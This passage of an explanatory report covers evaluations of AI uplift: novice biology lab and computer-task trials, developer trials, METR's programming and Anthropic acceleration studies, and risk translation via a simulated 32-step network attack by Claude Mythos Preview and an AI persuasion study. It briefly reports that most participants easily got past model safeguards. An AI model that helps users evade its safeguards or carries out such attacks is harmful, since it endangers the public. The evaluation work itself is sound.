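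The recoding changes the explanation for most of the failures. The original coding implied that 44 of the 48 people who requested materials and did not succeed had chosen correctly and then failed in the laboratory. The recoding reduces that number to 17, and the other 31 ended with an approach that could not have worked. The transcripts show that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, but this may not explain all 31 cases, because some participants may have asked poor questions or misunderstood good answers.

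Twelve of the 29 people succeeded, a rate of 41%, but Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the success rate for the hands-on work could be as high as that. The 29 had all chosen the right pieces, so they were probably more careful or capable than those who had not, and may have been better at the laboratory work too. Classifying people by their last attempt could also raise the figure, because it excludes anyone who began with the right pieces, failed in the laboratory and then switched to the wrong ones. The group is also small, so the Wilson interval is wide, from 26% to 59%.

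If all 60 people had started from a workable choice and succeeded 41% of the time, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That would be 32% of everyone with AI, compared with 18% of the internet group. This is an optimistic estimate of what correct advice on one decision might have achieved. If none of the 31 people who started from an unworkable choice could have done the practical work, correct advice would have added no successes.

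Researchers would need to recode the internet group in the same way to find out whether the models' advice was worse than what people found by searching. Under the original coding, the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, although people with AI made their first requests sooner.

### The dispute over hands-on skill

Much of the debate about the trial concerns tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people gain through practice and cannot easily learn from text. Some commentators thought the low success rates confirmed that tacit knowledge is a serious barrier to novices. Others thought the rates were low because mid-2025 models were not good enough.

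The pattern across tasks does not fit the first view well. Hong and colleagues had expected beginners to find cell culture difficult, because it depends on clean technique and on judging the health of cells by eye. More than half of the internet group succeeded at it, and AI seemed to help more with it than with any other task. AI gave no visible advantage in cloning, where much of the difficulty lay in choosing and checking sequences.

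Practical skill still matters, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable approach failed anyway. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe in words. The low rate of virus production in both groups is consistent with either view, because failure could come from poor technique, poor choices or too little time.

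Automation could make manual skill less important. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of computer-based biology tasks, describes a laboratory check in which an OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions for a robot that joined pieces of DNA. The robot did the manual work a novice would otherwise have done, though a person would still need access to a robot and would have to prepare it.

### Trials on computer-based tasks

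AI has had much larger effects on work that people can finish at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had several leading models with novices who had only the internet. The study used eight sets of tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Four of the sets also had scores from experts who had only the internet, and novices with AI did better than those experts on three of the four.

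The abstract describes the novices with AI as "4.16× more accurate", but the interval of 2.63 to 6.87 is for an odds ratio. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A rise from 5% to 17% or 18% multiplies the odds by about four but the accuracy by only about three and a half. The difference is larger when success is more common, so from a starting rate of 50%, the same odds ratio would raise accuracy to 81%, or 1.6 times as high. The 4.16 is not directly comparable with the 1.42 from the laboratory trial, which is a ratio of success rates.

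The study also provides less information about novices in general than its number of answers suggests. Six of the eight sets relied on ten people without scientific backgrounds, who alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47 people with scientific training and programming experience did the longer coding tasks, usually one each. Some participants had worked on testing language models or writing instructions for them, so they may have been better at using AI than most beginners.

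On one set, novices with AI scored slightly lower than those without it (0.53 against 0.58). Everyone had received the key research paper for that task, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of the searching that AI would have helped with. They also acknowledge that model refusals and a missing part of the instructions affected this result.

According to the abstract, 89.6% of participants with AI reported little difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. The detailed results show only that these participants gave no indication of difficulty, which is weaker evidence because people may not mention a problem they had.

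### Developers' own trials

Developers usually ask participants for written answers or plans, which take less time than laboratory work and avoid its hazards. They use the results when deciding whether a model has reached a weapons threshold. In 2024, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, giving some people in each group access to GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, biologists with access scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with access scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

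Anthropic's later trials found larger effects. Zhang and colleagues report that its trials in which novices used Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that specialists with the model scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task as those with only the internet. The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial with 33 participants in which scores were 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without it. Even the best plans were not fully workable.

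The table compares these studies with the laboratory trials, including the ten-person pilot at Los Alamos by Romero-Severson and colleagues.

| Study | Sample | Baseline | Endpoint | Result with AI against baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Internet | Completing three core laboratory tasks in eight weeks | 5.2% against 6.6%; not significant |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | Internet | Finishing a three-day laboratory task on the first attempt | 3 of 5 against 1 of 5; not significant |
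| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Internet | Accuracy on eight sets of computer-based tasks | Over 17% against about 5% |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 (2024) | 50 biologists and 50 students | Internet | Accuracy of written answers, on a ten-point scale | 0.88 points higher for biologists, 0.25 for students; not significant |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | PhD-level specialists | Internet | Score on a written virology task | 1.97 times as high |
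| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | 33 PhD-level specialists | Internet | Score on written plans | 0.64 against 0.37 |

The Mythos Preview scores differ by a factor of 1.73, compared with 1.97 for the older Opus 4.5. This doesn't show that the newer model helps less, because the tasks and participants may have differed, and the ratio has little room to grow when the internet group already does well. If the maximum score is 1 and the internet group scores 0.37, the ratio cannot exceed about 2.7.

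### Why the results differ

Part of the difference comes from the grading. A written plan can earn most of the marks and still contain one error that would make it fail. The main endpoint of the laboratory trial gave no partial credit, so a participant who completed only two of the three core tasks counted as a failure.

The model's role also changes with the task. In a computer task, it can often supply the whole answer, and the novice only has to recognize and submit it. On most of the question sets that Zhang and colleagues used, the best model alone did better than novices with AI, so the novices were missing some of the help available. In a laboratory, the model can work only from what the person describes or shows it, and 40% of the people with AI in the Active Site trial never uploaded an image.

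Test questions are usually precise and written by experts, whereas a beginner may not know what information a model needs. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models handled poor prompts much less reliably than 2026 models do. People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it less helpful, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

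Recent models still have difficulty choosing what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested agents on 20 decisions from real laboratory records. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. An expert could supply such a hint, but a novice probably could not. Gamow Labs, the company that built the test, ran each agent only once per task, so the exact scores are uncertain.

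OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a set of 100 tasks in November 2026. It argues that existing tests built from images in scientific papers may miss the ambiguous images and conflicting observations of ordinary laboratory work.

### What the trial leaves open about newer models

As of the end of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial that measures how much newer models help novices. The Active Site result therefore cannot show that uplift is still small. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that misled participants, and they expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

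Better advice does not necessarily lead to better laboratory results, because a novice still has to ask for the advice, trust it and carry it out. Large gains on computer tasks are not enough to show an improvement in the laboratory either, since the models of mid-2025 already produced such gains while the laboratory trial found no clear effect. The trial's null result for novices does not rule out uplift for trained biologists, who can recognize a wrong answer and already have the practical skills.

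One of the trial's organizers, writing for METR (2026), calls the result a snapshot of mid-2025 and says it is not yet known whether such trials overstate or understate real effects. The organizer proposes running a new trial about every six months. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running.

A larger effect in a future trial would not mean an equal increase in danger. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

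## Measuring speed-up in programming and AI research

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced programmers, who chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on. Most tasks could be finished in an hour or two. The programmers predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on it. Every programmer worked under both conditions, so the comparison did not depend on two groups being equally skilled.

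Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the programmers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 minutes with it. A programmer who thinks AI cut the time by 20% would guess that the task would have taken about 149 minutes without it.

The trial is a poor guide to current systems because it tested tools from early 2025. Its participants also knew their programs very well. One of them, Domenic, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. A newcomer to such a program might have gained more from AI. The finding about self-reports is still useful because it shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

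### Why METR's second trial became unreliable

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It recruited 47 new programmers and 10 from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 programmers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 of the same programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
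| Second trial, 47 new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR (2026) announced in February that it considered the new data unreliable, mainly because of selection effects. More programmers now refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

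In an invented example, a programmer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. With AI, seven take 9 hours each and three take 2 hours each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 69, a saving of 31%. If the programmer submits only the seven 9-hour tasks to a trial, even a perfectly run trial will measure a saving of just 10%.

METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they could not say how long a task had taken. METR thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds on the true speed-up, but only very weak evidence of its size. Some of the flaws could bias the estimates in either direction. For example, participants said the quality of the finished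 work differed between the two conditions, and a faster result may be worth less if it is worse.

METR considered assigning each person to use AI on all their tasks or none, which would stop people from choosing tasks to suit the rules. But even more people would refuse to join, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect. METR's other options included shorter, better-paid experiments and giving everyone the same task.

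### The fixed-task pilot

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot of that last option. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

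This design avoids the main problems of the second trial. Nobody has to work without AI, nobody can hold back a task, and a computer can measure how fast the script runs. However, the pilot measures only how much more the newer model helps than the older one, not how much either helps compared with no AI. Making one script faster is also only a small part of AI research.

The measured speed-up also depends on the level of performance used to compare the two groups. Optimization usually brings large gains early and small ones later. Suppose people with the older model cut a script's running time to 20 minutes after five hours of work and to 19 minutes after eight. If people with the newer model reach those levels after 4 and 4.4 hours, the same data give a speed-up of 1.25 at 20 minutes and 1.8 at 19 minutes.

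Active human time excludes computing costs and the time people spent waiting for an agent. METR published the pilot as a research note, a format that gets less review than its main reports.

### More code and more software

Studies that use records of ordinary work don't need to find people who will work without AI, but they often count activity instead of results. One common measure is the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues found pull requests at 2.09 times the baseline. A pull request can be anything from a single corrected word to a new feature, so this does not mean that users received twice as many improvements.

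Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but raised the number of releases, the versions of a program published for use, by only 30%. Downloads did not rise correspondingly. People still have to decide what to build, review the changes and test the result, and faster coding can leave more work waiting at each of these stages. The gap between activity and releases may be smaller than it looks, since 180% is the largest of the increases in activity and a single release can contain more changes than before.

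Anthropic has reported a larger increase in activity, with its contributors merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what this implies about a researcher's total output. He concludes that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled that output under every economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and no one else checked the mathematics.

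The disagreement is partly about whether code can replace other kinds of work. Suppose research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and each used to take half of a researcher's time. Even if coding became instant, the researcher could do only twice as much of the other work, so the useful amount of code could only double. If the amount of code increased eightfold, most of the extra code would not contribute to research. But the extra code may be valuable if researchers can use it in place of other work, for example by running ten experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. A commenter on Kwa's note gives a less favorable example, in which a team tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

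### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Evaluators can also estimate a company's speed-up from the models it produces. METR did this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Its staff examined test scores for unreleased models, computing data, staff numbers and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025, the index for Anthropic's models had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This figure compares rates of improvement, so it does not mean that the models became 1.9 times as capable. It also depends on each point on the index representing the same amount of progress, which nobody has shown for any test of this kind.

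METR's overall judgment was less precise than the index. As quoted by thezvi, METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that rate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment shared this view.

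*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the test scores are analyzed, and is 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 therefore understates the uncertainty, because it does not account for all the reasonable ways of doing the calculation.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, called Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training ended between July and October. Points at the end of a trend strongly influence its slope, and outsiders cannot test these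 models.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a different curve also fit the scores quite well: a sudden jump when Mythos appeared, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Separating the jump from the faster growth matters for forecasts, because the faster growth could continue, whereas a jump from introducing a larger type of model may not happen again. dprkay thinks METR's data count against there having been only a jump.

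METR acknowledged other reasons for caution. Performance may have improved faster on tasks that are easy to grade than on messier work, and unusually slow progress in the earlier period may have made later, normal progress look like acceleration. The estimate could also be too low for the coming year if agents automate more of the research.

### Testing the attribution to AI

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, so if that share applies to the increase above the old rate, AI would account for 0.72 of the increase and other causes for 0.18. Progress without the added help from AI would then have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. If the true acceleration were only 1.3, AI would account for 0.24 of the 0.3 increase.

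These figures concern the change since October 2025, when Anthropic's staff were already using AI. They do not measure how much slower the company would be without AI.

METR reached its conclusion partly by elimination. It was confident that training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain the acceleration. Steady growth in training compute was already part of the earlier trend, so that growth would have had to accelerate to explain the change, and METR found that it had not accelerated enough.

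Ruling out one possible cause establishes another only if the list of causes is complete and there is evidence against all the rest. Anthropic could also have sped up by hiring more researchers, finding better training methods, improving its data or using more computing power for experiments. It could have concentrated on the kinds of task in the index, which would raise the scores faster than general ability.

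METR based its attribution of the speed-up to AI on more than ruling out other explanations. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI use having doubled the pace of progress. METR also had data on staff numbers, algorithmic efficiency and which employees had contributed to which advances, so it could examine several of the other explanations directly. Readers cannot repeat that examination because of Anthropic's redactions. METR thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share had grown since. NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes the attribution as the researchers' guess, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for it.

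The causes may also interact, as models and harnesses do. For example, extra computing power for experiments is more useful when agents can set up and monitor many experiments at once. If a lab gains both together, the share of the speed-up credited to AI depends on whether AI is counted before or after the extra computing power, so even complete data might not give a single correct percentage.

A stronger test would vary access to AI while keeping other things the same. Anthropic could give a new internal model to some randomly chosen teams a month before others and compare what they achieve. Teams share results, which would make the difference harder to measure, but the comparison would not depend on listing every possible cause.

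The existing evidence makes an acceleration likely and a substantial contribution from AI plausible. It does not support treating 80% as a measurement.

### Replies to the assessment

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who agreed with many of METR's conclusions, also pointed to a limit METR had found. ETV Bharat quotes his summary that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own", though the pace could accelerate further by default. On 5 November, he promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks", but the company did not appear to have published it by the end of the month.

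thezvi did not find the result surprising and criticized people who did. According to that commentary, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. If METR's staff expected a small effect, they are less likely to have simply found what they were looking for. METR's finances also give it some independence. It lives on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies provide it with access to their models, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports.

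Brinsa reports that METR had also calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. That figure's agreement with Anthropic's own is weaker confirmation than it may seem, because both come from the company's records and an error there could affect both.

Naam, who doubts that test scores reflect progress on real work, says he used little Anthropic data because the company has not published information as detailed as OpenAI's. His criticism of other measures may apply to Anthropic's index too, but he could not check.

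### What agents can and cannot do in research

In a November 2026 report on work inside the company, OpenAI found that agents had become better at long research tasks since March, but that people remained central to the research. Agents succeeded at 35% of tasks that involved launching training runs, less than half their success rate at monitoring such runs.

The report also gives figures for agent use. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, 62% more than in September. The heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day. These figures measure an input to research, and use can double because researchers are getting more done or because they are running more attempts that fail.

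OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power. A researcher who would accept the first trade thinks 60 people with agents are worth at least as much as 100 without them, so each person with agents is worth about 1.7 people without. If larger teams are less efficient per person, the implied gain is smaller. These answers are still opinions about a hypothetical choice, but researchers may answer more carefully when asked about giving up colleagues than when asked how many times faster they are.

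None of these figures shows that agents can do research on their own. The best direct test is the study by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (July 2026). Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 produced two papers, and the original authors rejected both. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the two research questions had a similar outcome. Epoch AI's test of whether agents could discover a new training method also found little real improvement.

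These failures are compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic, because METR learned that AI was speeding up research there mainly by assisting people. An agent that cannot judge which result is worth publishing may still save a researcher weeks of programming. Two papers are also too few to show how often agents fail, and the models in the study are older than those Anthropic was using internally by October.

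### Reports of a twelvefold speed-up

In informal Slack polls, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express reports that this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because one person's speed-up is not the same as the company's.

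An earlier claim that Mythos had made Anthropic's employees four times as productive met similar doubts. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess that the true figure was about 1.55 times. It also estimates that a real fourfold speed-up of employees' work would make AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast.

Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, is one way to see why a large speed-up in part of the work can have a much smaller effect on the whole. If a fraction f of the work becomes k times faster and the rest does not change, the overall speed-up is:

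S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If AI makes half of the work in a 100-hour project 12 times faster, that half takes about 4 hours (50 / 12) instead of 50. The other half still takes 50 hours, so the total is about 54 hours and the overall speed-up is about 1.85 times (100 / 54). If AI accelerates 52% of the work instead of half, the speed-up is about 1.9 times.

| Share of the work accelerated | That share 2 times faster | 6 times faster | 12 times faster | Instant |
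|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.14 | 1.26 | 1.30 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.71 | 1.85 | 2.00 |
| 75% | 1.60 | 2.67 | 3.20 | 4.00 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 4.00 | 5.71 | 10.00 |

If AI speeds up half of the work, making that half 12 times faster instead of 6 raises the overall speed-up by only about 8%. Extending AI's help to three quarters of the work, at the same 12-fold speed, raises the overall speed-up by a further 73%. Asking which parts of a job AI still does not speed up is therefore more informative than asking how fast the accelerated parts have become.

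The example only illustrates how employees' reports of 12 and a company-wide figure of 1.9 could both be true. The 12 is the employees' opinion of their own productivity, while the 1.9 is a change in how fast models improve on a set of tests. No evidence shows that AI has accelerated half of Anthropic's work, and the employees may have overestimated their speed-up, as the programmers in METR's first trial did.

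The formula also works only if people keep doing the same mixture of work. In practice, they do more of the tasks that have become faster, as the eightfold increase in Anthropic's code suggests. A researcher who used to write one analysis program a week and now writes 12 may accurately report a twelvefold increase in programs, even if the extra 11 add little.

To test the explanation, Anthropic would need records of how its staff divided their time before they had the agents. Records from October would be misleading, because in the example the accelerated half of the work now takes only about 8% of the total time.

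## From success at tasks to large-scale effects in the world

Greatly speeding up one part of a job may barely change how long the whole job takes, and success at a task may similarly have little effect on society. A system may be able to break into a test network, change a stranger's opinion or finish a freelance project, but its effect on crime, elections or employment also depends on how many people use it for these purposes, what else they need, and how everyone else responds.

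### Chains and repeated attempts

Some effects occur only if every step in a sequence succeeds. If an attack has five steps and each has an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole attack has a 0.8^5, or 33%, chance of success. Other effects need only one success among many attempts. If a fraudulent message has a 1% chance of deceiving each person who receives it, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 messages works is 1 − 0.99^300, or 95%. Many real threats combine the two, because each attempt requires every step to succeed but the attacker can try repeatedly.

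For a given success rate per step or message, shared causes of failure raise the chance that every step of an attack succeeds and lower the chance that at least one of many messages does. Suppose the attack has an 80% chance at each step because 80% of attackers have a tool that always works and the rest have one that never does. The whole attack then succeeds 80% of the time instead of 33%. In the fraud example, suppose a spam filter has a 90% chance of blocking all the messages, and if it misses them, each has a 10% chance of working. Each message still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success in 300 falls from 95% to about 10%.

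Testing the steps separately can also give too high an estimate. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often do well on single tasks, such as writing code, but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or recover from their own errors.

Defenders can respond to early attempts. If they learn enough from every ten fraudulent messages to halve the success rate of the next ten, the chance that at least one succeeds never exceeds about 18%, however many the attacker sends.

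Physical and institutional delays give defenders time to respond. If preparing an attack takes a year and each month brings a 10% chance of discovery, only about 28% of such attacks will stay secret until they are ready (0.9^12). Delays also limit the number of attempts, since a group can send 300 messages in a minute but cannot carry out 300 year-long projects. They slow beneficial effects too. For example, a drug that an AI system designs in a day still has to go through clinical trials.

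### From a simulated network to real attacks

The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step test, is a chain of this kind. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a simulated corporate network with several machines, where the goal is to steal data from a protected internal database. The AI system has to survey the network, exploit flaws, steal login details, move between machines and work out how unfamiliar software functions. It has standard hacking tools and a budget of up to 100 million tokens.

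The two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 and 6 of 10 attempts. If the steps were equally hard and independent, these results would correspond to success rates of 96.3% and 98.4% per step. The assumptions are unrealistic and both counts are uncertain, but the calculation shows how a small gain in reliability per step can double the success rate of a long attack.

AISI says the simulation has no active defenders or defensive tools, and that Mythos Preview is not penalized for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI also told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. AISI therefore concludes only that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems once it has access. A real attacker also has to choose a victim, break into its network, profit from the stolen data and avoid arrest.

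Even weak defenses could greatly reduce the success rate of such a long attack. Suppose each step has a 5% chance of alerting someone who stops the attack. Only 19% of attacks would pass all 32 steps unnoticed (0.95^32), so a 30% success rate would fall to about 6%. But an attacker who tried 50 such networks independently would still have a 95% chance of breaking into at least one. Unless companies warn each other, such defenses do more to protect a particular company than to prevent attacks altogether.

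Researchers have begun to test systems against active defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* describes simulated networks in which AI agents strengthen the defenses, watch for intruders and respond to them. The attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the network. This shows that AI can also help defenders, but many real companies have no such agents. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues at RAND argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026) that tests now need active defenders because systems have become too capable for simpler tests. Tests with active defenders cost more, and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

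The Last Ones is also only one network, and results on others differ. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), the best system solved 16.1% of the tasks that involved attacking websites and 31.7% of those that began after a break-in.

### From one conversation to an election

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders. Nearly 7,000 people were the audience in four experiments. In three of them, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell participants which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

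| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control | AI's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters had chosen the proposals, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practiced against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The figures for coached debaters come from a slightly different analysis, in which the AI's advantage before coaching was 6.0 points.

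The advantage seems to come from how much information the AI could supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, whether or not the claims were accurate. But people in the experiment could not paste in prepared text, which a real campaign could use to reply faster.

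In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI was therefore just over three times as effective, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' interval runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is better established, with an interval of 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

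The effects faded. Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4. The effect on a new donation was also undetectable after about four and a half months.

Predicting the effect on an election would also require knowing how many voters a campaign could reach, how many would take part in a long conversation, how much a change of opinion affects voting, and how much of the effect would last until election day. Suppose a campaign in an electorate of one million persuades 20,000 people to have such a conversation. Suppose also that each point of opinion change raises the chance of voting for its candidate by one percentage point, which the study did not test. Conversations just before the vote would gain about 2,580 votes, and conversations many months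 earlier about 380. Either gain could decide a very close election but not most others.

An AI system could hold the 20,000 conversations at little expense, so the campaign's main difficulty would be getting people to take part. The study's participants were paid volunteers, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Rival campaigns could use the same systems, which would cancel part of the effect. Repeated conversations could make the effect larger or longer-lasting, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this.

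Other experiments have tested something closer to voting. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a study in which AI agents persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. But an experiment that assigns people to conversations with AI agents cannot show how many voters would choose to have them.

### From freelance projects to the labor market

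*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI systems can complete freelance projects that people do at a computer, such as designing a product, editing audio or drawing a floor plan. Its 240 projects come mostly from professionals on the freelance website Upwork. Three evaluators compare each AI result with the professional's, and a majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

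The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reported a rate of 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. According to The Decoder, this covered only 218 of the 240 projects, which means about 35 successes. If the other 22 projects had all failed, the rate would have been 14.6%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8%, or about 38 of 240, with a 95% Wilson interval of 12% to 21%.

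These figures don't mean that AI can automate 16% of remote work. The projects in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to clients or working in a team, such as tutoring and project management, and AI systems might do worse at it. They also left out programming the parts of websites that users don't see, because evaluators could not easily judge it, and AI systems might do better there. The overall rate for remote work could therefore be higher or lower. In addition, most remote workers are employees rather than freelancers, and their jobs include deciding what needs doing and coordinating with colleagues.

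Projects also differ in size. Half cost $200 or less, but the average price was $633. In the original test, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects, but those projects accounted for 1.2% of the total value ($1,720 of $143,991). A success rate based on money or hours can therefore differ greatly from one based on the number of projects.

The test does not account for the effort and money needed to find the successes. A client who gave Fable 5 every project would have to reject about five results for each one worth accepting, without a professional version for comparison. The computing budget was up to $150 per project. If every attempt used all of it, each accepted result would cost about $950, more than the average price of a project. The true figure is lower because most attempts did not use the full budget. A sensible client would also choose projects that suit the system, which would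 reduce both the number of rejected results and the cost of each accepted one.

The automation rate can also understate AI's effect on work. An unacceptable floor plan counts as a failure even if an architect could correct it in an hour and save a day. The figure was much higher on OpenAI's GDPval, which uses shorter, more precisely described tasks, where Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* reports that evaluators preferred Claude Opus 4.1's work to a professional's 47% of the time. Neither test measures how much time a person saves by working with AI.

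The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% is good evidence of progress, but better models account for only part of it. For the newer models, the Center for AI Safety also used stronger harnesses, added a second agent to criticize the work, and raised the budget per project from $30 to $50 ($150 for Fable 5).

Projects that took people longer were no harder for the models, so a time horizon fits these results poorly. The horizon for software tasks therefore can't predict when AI will be able to complete a week-long design project.

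### Marginal risk and expected harm

A system can be capable of causing harm without adding much to the existing danger. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call the added danger marginal risk. They wrote about models whose weights anyone can download, and asked how much these add to the risk from closed models and older technology such as search engines. Their method has six steps:

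1. Identify the threat and who would carry it out.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without the new model.
3. Describe the existing defenses.
4. Look for evidence of how much the model adds to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

When they applied these steps to earlier research, they found that most studies of misuse did not give enough evidence to judge the marginal risk. For example, researchers might show that a model writes convincing fraudulent emails without checking whether criminals already have enough of them or whether spam filters would still work.

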